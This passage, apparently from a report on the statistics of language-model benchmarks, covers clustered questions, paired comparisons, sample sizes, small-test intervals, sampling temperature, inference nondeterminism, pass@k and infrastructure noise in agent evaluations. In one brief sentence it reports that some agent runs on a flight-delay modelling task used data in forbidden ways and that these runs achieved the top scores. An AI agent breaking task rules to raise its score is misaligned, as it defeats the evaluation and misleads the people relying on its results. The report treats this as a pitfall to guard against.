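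Correlation within groups of questions multiplies the variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between marks in the same group. MGSM has ten questions per group, so Miller's figures imply a ρ of about 0.28.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a test that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained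 the true value only about half the time.

The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical system, differences between projects explained only about 3 percent of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks taken from two projects gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that redraws whole groups. Its 95% intervals covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu then took ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98% for pass@1.

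Only some question labels define groups in this sense. The mathematics test MATH-500 sorts its problems into 35 categories by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the true value 58 percent of the time when Qiu drew whole categories at random, so that the mixture changed from draw to draw, and 99 percent of the time when every draw had the same mixture. An analyst should therefore cluster by subject only if another version of the test might have covered different subjects.

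### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract one mark from the other on each question and treat the differences, D, as a single sample. Their average is the gap between the scores, and its standard error is √(Var(D)/n). The variance of a difference is

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' marks. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. If both models' marks have the same variance V and a correlation of r, then Var(D) = 2V(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and makes the standard error 29 percent smaller. With no correlation, pairing gains nothing, and with a negative one, which is unusual, the paired error is larger.

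When answers are marked right or wrong, the score difference D on a question is zero if both models succeed or both fail. Only discordant questions, which exactly one model gets right, contribute to the gap between the models' average scores. If d is the share of discordant questions and δ is the gap, then Var(D) = d − δ².

Models A and B from the start of the report solved 155 and 165 of 500 tasks, and the unpaired standard error of the difference was about 3 points. Suppose B solved 40 tasks that A failed, and A solved 30 that B failed. Then d is 0.14, the paired standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from -1.3 to 5.3 points. If those counts were instead 15 and 5, the totals would still be 155 and 165, but the standard error would be 0.9 points and the interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The first result could easily be due to chance, while the second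 is fairly good evidence that B is better at such tasks.

Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two total scores. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. For a paired comparison this requires

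n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / δ²

independent questions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions.

In Miller's worked example, Var(D) is 1/9 and the gap is 3 points, which gives 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example contains a slip, since the correlation of 0.5 that it assumes would make Var(D) 1/12 and the answer 727. The figure of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The advice is still sensible, because right-or-wrong marks often need more questions than either figure:

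| True gap | Questions needed if 10% are discordant | If 30% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 |

With 500 tasks, 14 percent of them discordant as in the first case above, a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 4.7 points or more.

Kotawala applied this reasoning to 40 comparisons on the public Open LLM Leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) The knowledge test MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but these were too few to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. A gap counts as resolved here if the test would have at least 80 percent power to detect a gap of the observed size. This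 standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.

The number of unresolved gaps rose to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subject categories as groups. By the same reasoning as for MATH-500, six applies to claims about subjects outside the test, while four is the better figure for claims about more questions in the same 14 subjects.

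Sample-size calculators can also mislead. For two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number of questions is 1,028. Three widely used formulas and programs return a figure for unpaired data, and multiplying it by 1 − 0.3 to adjust for the correlation gives 515. The tools are not at fault, but their output covers the variance of only one model's marks, while a difference contains the variance of both.

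Tests with a few dozen tasks can detect only large effects. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates the power of its own comparisons, which had 60 tasks per benchmark. An exact paired test takes the tasks where the two models' results differ and calculates how often fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. Five such tasks that all favour one model give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so significance at the 0.05 level requires a difference on at least six of the 60 tasks, a gap of ten points. A method that improved 5 percent of tasks would reach significance only 7.9 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time would take 157 tasks. These figures assume the most favourable case, in which the method never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

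### When the normal approximation fails

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. Expensive benchmarks may have too few questions for this to hold. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. If a model solves all 15, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which implies that the model would be certain to solve another 15 problems too.

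To find out how often the intervals fail, they simulated tests for 100 true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often intervals calculated by several methods contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5 percent of the time. Coverage was worse in smaller tests, and the bootstrap also did poorly. Clustered standard errors did not solve the problem when questions came in groups. In paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its nominal coverage in small tests.

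A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is modest, and it matters less than ignoring strong clustering, but better methods take no extra work. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Because it calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy rather than from the observed score, it does not shrink to zero width when the score is 100 percent. For 15 right answers out of 15, it runs from 80 to 100 percent.

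The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution over the accuracies considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, k right answers out of n give a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and its middle 95 percent is called a credible interval. For 15 right answers out of 15, the interval runs from 79 to 99.8 percent.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. They also ran simulations in which the prior did not match, for example with models that were mostly very good or very bad, and Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. They deliberately give no exact cutoff for how many questions are enough, because it depends on the case.

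Later simulations support part of their advice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for tests with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. But for paired comparisons, an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. The Bonett-Price interval is the ordinary paired interval with one imaginary question added to each of the two discordant counts. None of the bootstrap intervals reached 95 percent coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 items, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them for smaller tests.

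### Borrowing information across small tests

A Wilson interval for five questions is valid but too wide to be of much use. If a benchmark consists of many small categories, a hierarchical model can narrow the intervals by using each category's results to inform the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute and intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses mixed models of the kind described in the previous section, with a prior on every parameter.

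The central idea is partial pooling, which moves each category's estimated accuracy towards that of the other categories, and moves it further when the category has few questions. Suppose a model gets all four questions right in one category and 180 of 200 in another, and the remaining categories suggest that accuracies cluster around 60 percent. If we count that information as ten extra questions in each category, six of them answered correctly, the first estimate falls from 100 percent to (4 + 6)/(4 + 10), or 71 percent, and the second falls from 90 percent to (180 + 6)/(200 + 10), or 89 percent. In a real analysis, the data help to determine how much weight the other categories get.

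In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with about 47 percent accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with about 84 percent accuracy. The pooled score is about 78 percent because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain accuracies. This is a different estimand, one that gives coding and reasoning equal weight, though Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction. Whether it is preferable depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

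Another demonstration used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the AI models succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own probability of success fitted these results better than one that did not. Ten identical results on a task provide little more information than one about how an AI model would do on other tasks, so further attempts add little.

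The demonstrations do not include a coverage simulation like that of Bowyer and colleagues, and all their benchmarks have at least 20 questions. The case for using hierarchical models on very small tests therefore rests mainly on experience in other fields. With four questions in a category, the estimate depends heavily on the prior and on whether the other categories are comparable. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is open to criticism, and they recommend checking what results it implies before looking at the data.

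### Questions that nobody drew at random

When these intervals refer to new questions, they all assume random sampling, which benchmark builders seldom use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0 percent used convenience sampling, taking questions that were easy to obtain, and only 17.1 percent used random or stratified sampling. Convenience sampling can distort the content of a test. For example, AIME competitors may not use calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a benchmark made from AIME problems contains few awkward ones. A critic can reasonably object that a standard error calculated from such questions describes variation from a random draw that never took place.

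A score reported without an interval still relies on the assumption that the test questions are a sample. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* notes that people almost never care about the particular items in a test, and report the score because they expect it to generalize. Anyone who takes a score of 33 percent on a coding benchmark as a measure of coding ability is treating the tasks as a sample and implicitly assuming that the error is zero.

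The interval then refers to a hypothetical population, the questions that the same people would have produced by the same method. It shows roughly how much the score would vary if they wrote or collected another set of the same size. It can be slightly too wide if they would balance the topics each time, as the MATH-500 results suggest. It does not include any systematic difference between their questions and the tasks that users care about. In Qiu's experiment with SWE-bench Verified, for example, giving each software project, instead of each task, an equal chance of selection lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. A larger sample selected in the same way would not have removed this shift.

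The reply does not work if the authors kept questions because a particular model had failed them. That model's score is then low by construction, and its interval cannot be compared with the interval of a model they did not use to filter questions. Readers can discover this only if the authors explain how they chose the questions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to describe and justify their sampling strategy and, if the sample was not random, to discuss how far their conclusions generalize.

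## Variance between repeated answers from one model

When a model answers each question once, the standard error of its score combines variance from the questions with variance from the answers. The law of total variance separates the two. If x is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, the variance of a single mark is

Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

where E means the average over questions. Var(x) is the question variance and E[x(1 − x)] is the answer variance. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer variance by K and leaves the question variance unchanged.

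### How much averaging can gain

In Miller's example, x takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often, so the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. The last column below uses these variances for a test with 500 questions.

| Answers per question | Variance of a question's average mark | Compared with one answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 100% | 2.24 points |
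| 2 | 1/6 | 67% | 1.83 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 1.58 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 44% | 1.49 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 33% | 1.29 points |

Sampling four answers per question halves the variance, and sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. Miller advises increasing the number of answers per question, K, only until the answer variance divided by K is much smaller than the question variance.

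Adding new questions reduces the standard error more than repeating existing ones. In this example, 2,000 questions answered once give a standard error of 1.12 points, compared with 1.58 for 500 questions answered four times, at about the same computing cost. Evaluators repeat answers because new questions are expensive to write.

On multiple-choice tests where the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, an evaluator can avoid the answer variance by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score. This gives the bottom row of the table from a single pass. It doesn't work for reasoning models or agents, because their final answer depends on a long text that they sample first.

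### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against turning the temperature down to 0 to remove the answer variance, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which needs less computation than averaging repeated answers but can increase the question variance. Suppose the questions in the example are true-or-false and the model answers with a single token. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if x was above one half and always gets it wrong if x was below. The answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

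Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If x, the probability of a correct answer, is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the expected score is 67 percent at the original temperature and 75 percent at temperature 0.

Wang found the same exchange on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between pairs of models, answer variance made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and question variance made up most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Changing the temperature can also shift scores by a large amount. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0, with the same surrounding software. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

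Temperature 0 didn't make those coding scores steadier. In all six combinations of model and software, the standard deviation between runs was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature, though ten runs per setting are too few to prove an increase in any one combination. On mathematics tests, however, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that low temperatures gave steadier but lower scores. It recommends using the temperature at which each model performs best and controlling the noise with repeated runs. An evaluator who follows this advice should choose the temperature using questions that are not in the test, since the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

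### Why answers differ at temperature 0

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

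*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that a language model's repeated answers vary because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) add numbers depends on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control. The article argues that a common explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

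Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the work between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, each processor handles whole requests and calculates a + b + c + d. The results may differ only in the last digits, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on which is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of chips can also change the text.

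Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 only delays the split. For DeepSWE-preview, it moved the median position of the first differing token from the 5th to the 56th, in texts many thousands of tokens long. The timing and output of the tools that agents use can also vary.

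### What deterministic inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software and one with the new kernels.

The new kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports timings of 26 seconds for the standard software and 42 for the deterministic version. That is 61.5 percent more time but only 38 percent less throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) seems to confuse the two when it reports a throughput loss of about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead to about 34 percent.

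The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. It suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, then checking it and redoing it where necessary, only for the requests that need a deterministic answer.

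Zhao and colleagues measured an even larger slowdown. Batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut throughput by up to 74 percent. Their system keeps the fast kernels but processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the kernels always run operations in the same order. A step takes 32.6 milliseconds, and throughput is 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The system guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software versions.

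Their system also gives each request its own random seed, so a repeated request produces the same text at any temperature. This helps anyone who wants to check a published score exactly, but it does not make the score more accurate, because the recorded answers are still one draw from the many the model could have given. Wang also points out that a fixed seed works only for exactly the same model. A slightly different model makes a new draw, so a comparison between the two contains as much answer variance as before.

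### Repeated runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks across their repeated runs. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points and a median standard deviation of 1.5.

From these figures they calculated how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a gap of Δ between two agents with 80 percent power, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each agent needs

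n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap takes 36. With the largest observed σ, the figures are 13 and 51. The formula treats σ as known. A team that can afford only two or three runs can't estimate it reliably from them and has to borrow a value from someone else's experiment.

The spread between runs also shows how much of a mark's variance comes from differences between repeated answers to the same task. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4 percent on average with one of the two sets of software, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Squaring 0.015 and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a variance of 0.11 between repeated answers. The total variance of a mark is 0.23 when the average score is 34.4 percent, so differences between answers and differences between tasks contributed about equally.

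Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much greater depth. They gave an agent a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and allowed the agent 40 experiments to improve it. They scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148. They ran the task 584 times, including 52 times for each of six agent-model pairings.

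Scores from repeated runs of the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. If a team compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent would score higher 28 to 44 percent of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, or seven standard errors over about 150 runs per model. But someone who ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28 percent of the time. Training the flight-delay programs contributed very little to this spread, since retraining one changed its score by only about 0.0002.

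A few runs were enough to get a good program. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median result by 0.0081. However, the selection has to exclude attempts that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment used data in ways the task forbade, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

The run counts are higher here than for SWE-bench Verified, mainly because there is only one task. A SWE-bench Verified score averages over 500 tasks, so most of the luck in individual attempts cancels out.

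### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 averages over attempts, so a model that solves the same half of the tasks every time gets the same score as one that solves every task half of the time. Pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") show the difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. With five attempts, the first model scores 50 percent on both measures, while the second scores 97 percent on pass@5 and 3 percent on pass^5.

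To estimate them, an evaluator makes m attempts at each task, with m at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. For one task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. If a model succeeds in six of ten attempts, 45 pairs of attempts are possible. Six of them contain two failures and 15 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 87 percent and pass^2 is 33 percent.

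| Model and software | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Bjarnason and colleagues, who measured these values, describe pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is a property of the model, so more data does not shrink it the way it narrows a confidence interval. Pass@k is the relevant figure when something, such as a proof checker, can reliably pick out the successful attempt. Pass^k matters more to a customer who needs the agent to work every time.

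Pass@k is a poor choice for ranking models from a small number of attempts. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 80 attempts at each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. They then measured how many attempts it took for each measure's ranking to settle on the one from all 80. On two of the sets, average accuracy took about 44 and 27 attempts, and the pass@k measures took about 70 and 49. On the other two, from the competition AIME, pass@k often never reached that ranking. They present their own measure as a Bayesian estimate, but with a uniform prior it ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. The comparison somewhat favours average accuracy, because they used it to define the correct ranking. A model that succeeds rarely but on many different problems can deserve a higher rank under pass@k.

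### Small mathematics tests

Answer variance is especially troublesome on tests with a few dozen questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, with a different seed for the answers each time. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so a single extra right answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure probably describes the full range of scores, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their main table, the largest standard deviation on AIME'24 is 8.9. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size. (They call this averaging "bootstrapping", although it involves new answers and not redrawn data.)

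They then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs on the smaller tests and three on the larger ones. Many of these models were versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight R1-Distill that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
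| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues reported significant gains across benchmarks for only one of the seven further-trained models in the table, DeepScaleR. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly on AIME'24, but the researchers judged that these gains did not carry over significantly to AIME'25 and attributed this to overfitting.

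Claims about other kinds of training held up better. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains when it started from Qwen base models, which had received no instruction training. One method raised a 7-billion-weight model from 64.3 to 79.4 percent on MATH-500. Gains from fine-tuning on stronger models' worked solutions also held up. OpenThinker scored 30.5 percent on AIME'24 and 26.0 percent on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 percent for the model it started from.

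Hochlehnert and colleagues judge the R1-Distill models more strictly than answer variance alone would justify. They argue that the gains fall within the range of R1-Distill's own runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points is 3.7, so answer sampling is unlikely to explain leads of that size on those 30 problems. On AIME'25 the leads shrank to 1.7 and 4.7 points. Overfitting could explain this, but so could the choice of problems, because a model can easily do better on one set of 30 than on another.

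### Answer variance in paired comparisons

Question variance limits how much repeated answers can improve the precision of a single model's score. In a paired comparison of two models, answer variance makes up a larger share of the total, because pairing cancels much of the question variance but none of the answer variance. The models sample their answers independently, so their answer variances add.

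Suppose two models both match Miller's example, and their chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.9. For the difference between their scores, the question variance is 2 × 1/12 × (1 − 0.9), or 1/60, and the answer variance is 2 × 1/6, or 1/3, which is twenty times as large. Taking four answers per question from each model would cut the total variance of the difference by 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single model's score.

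Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models using millions of individual marks. The analysis, first released in December 2025 and since revised, found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. The ratio was lowest, at about one sixth, for two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

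For the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant between two typical models scoring around 50 percent:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

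Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80 percent power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the published scores. When each model has answered every question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), the standard error of one model's score. This approximation is less reliable on multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing. All of Wang's data come from tests with right-or-wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for questions that come in groups.

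An analyst estimating the question variance of a difference must subtract the answer variance that remains in the averages, as in the analysis of variance. On MATH-500, with five answers per question, omitting this step made Wang's estimates wrong by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 redrawn questions.

Averaging enough answers can make a trivial difference between models statistically significant. Wang imagines two models taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 61 percent chance. Averaging enough answers to each question would make the one-point gap clear, but if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100 percent.

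### What repeated runs leave out

Reruns use the same questions, so the spread between them doesn't show how much scores would vary with different questions. DeepSWE-preview's average over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points as an estimate of its performance on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. As an estimate of its performance on other tasks of the same kind, that average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which more runs could reduce only to 1.5. The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for a 2-point gap can establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but whether it would also be better on other tasks depends on how consistently it leads from task to task.

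Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on answer noise alone. Researchers make a similar assumption when they judge noise by how much a model's score curve wobbles during training, since every point on the curve comes from the same questions. In one of Wang's examples, version B of a model stayed above version A throughout training on SWE-bench Verified. A paired analysis with one answer per task put the lead at only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, so judging by the curve worked in this case, because answer noise was much larger than question noise.

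Repeated runs of one model also don't measure the variance from retraining. DeepScaleR's ten runs on AIME cannot show whether the same reinforcement learning would beat R1-Distill again with a different training seed.

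## Differences caused by hardware, prompts and graders

Ten runs of an agent in one laboratory usually share the same prompt, hardware, time limit and grader. If the prompt lowers the agent's score by two points, it does so in all ten runs. This error doesn't add to the variation between runs, and averaging more runs makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

Measurement science distinguishes these two kinds of variation with the terms repeatability and reproducibility. The first part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), defines both. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator in one laboratory applies the same method to identical items, with the same equipment, within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, different operators in different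 laboratories apply the method to identical items with different equipment. The 2023 edition describes these as two extremes, with the least and the most variation between results, and allows for intermediate conditions. For a benchmark, the identical item is the trained model, so reproducibility in this sense does not involve retraining.

ISO treats each result as the sum of a general mean, a laboratory component of bias and a random error. The laboratory component differs between laboratories but stays the same whenever one laboratory repeats the test. If L laboratories each run a test R times, the variance of the overall average is

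U/L + W/(LR)

where U is the variance between laboratories and W is the variance between runs in one laboratory. Suppose set-ups shift a score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the median for the coding agents in the previous section. A laboratory that runs the test ten times would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points from its own runs. As an estimate of the general mean, its average really has a standard error of 2.1 points. Two laboratories that run the test once each do better, at 1.8.

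When two models take a test in the same set-up, anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out of the difference between them, but an effect that helps one model more than the other remains. When each developer tests its own model in its own set-up, both kinds of effect remain in the difference between the published scores.

### Machine resources on Terminal-Bench

An agent works on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic began the study published in February 2026 as *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were also failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's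 system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short excesses.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit, with the same Claude model, surrounding software and tasks.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
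| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly removed spurious failures. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2, a change within the noise. The rise was small because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from agents solving tasks that they would otherwise have failed without crashing. With more memory, they could install large software packages and run demanding tests.

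Resource limits can also favour one model over another. In a task about fitting a statistical network, some models first install the standard Python packages for data analysis, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models program the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. Resource limits have a smaller effect on tests that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

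Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, and that they set the two so that scores at either end differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard. However, with few enough runs, almost any two limits would meet it. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched.

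Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose the resource settings for version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample resources and then finding settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, a partial exception, sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but its generous limits no longer reward agents for working efficiently.

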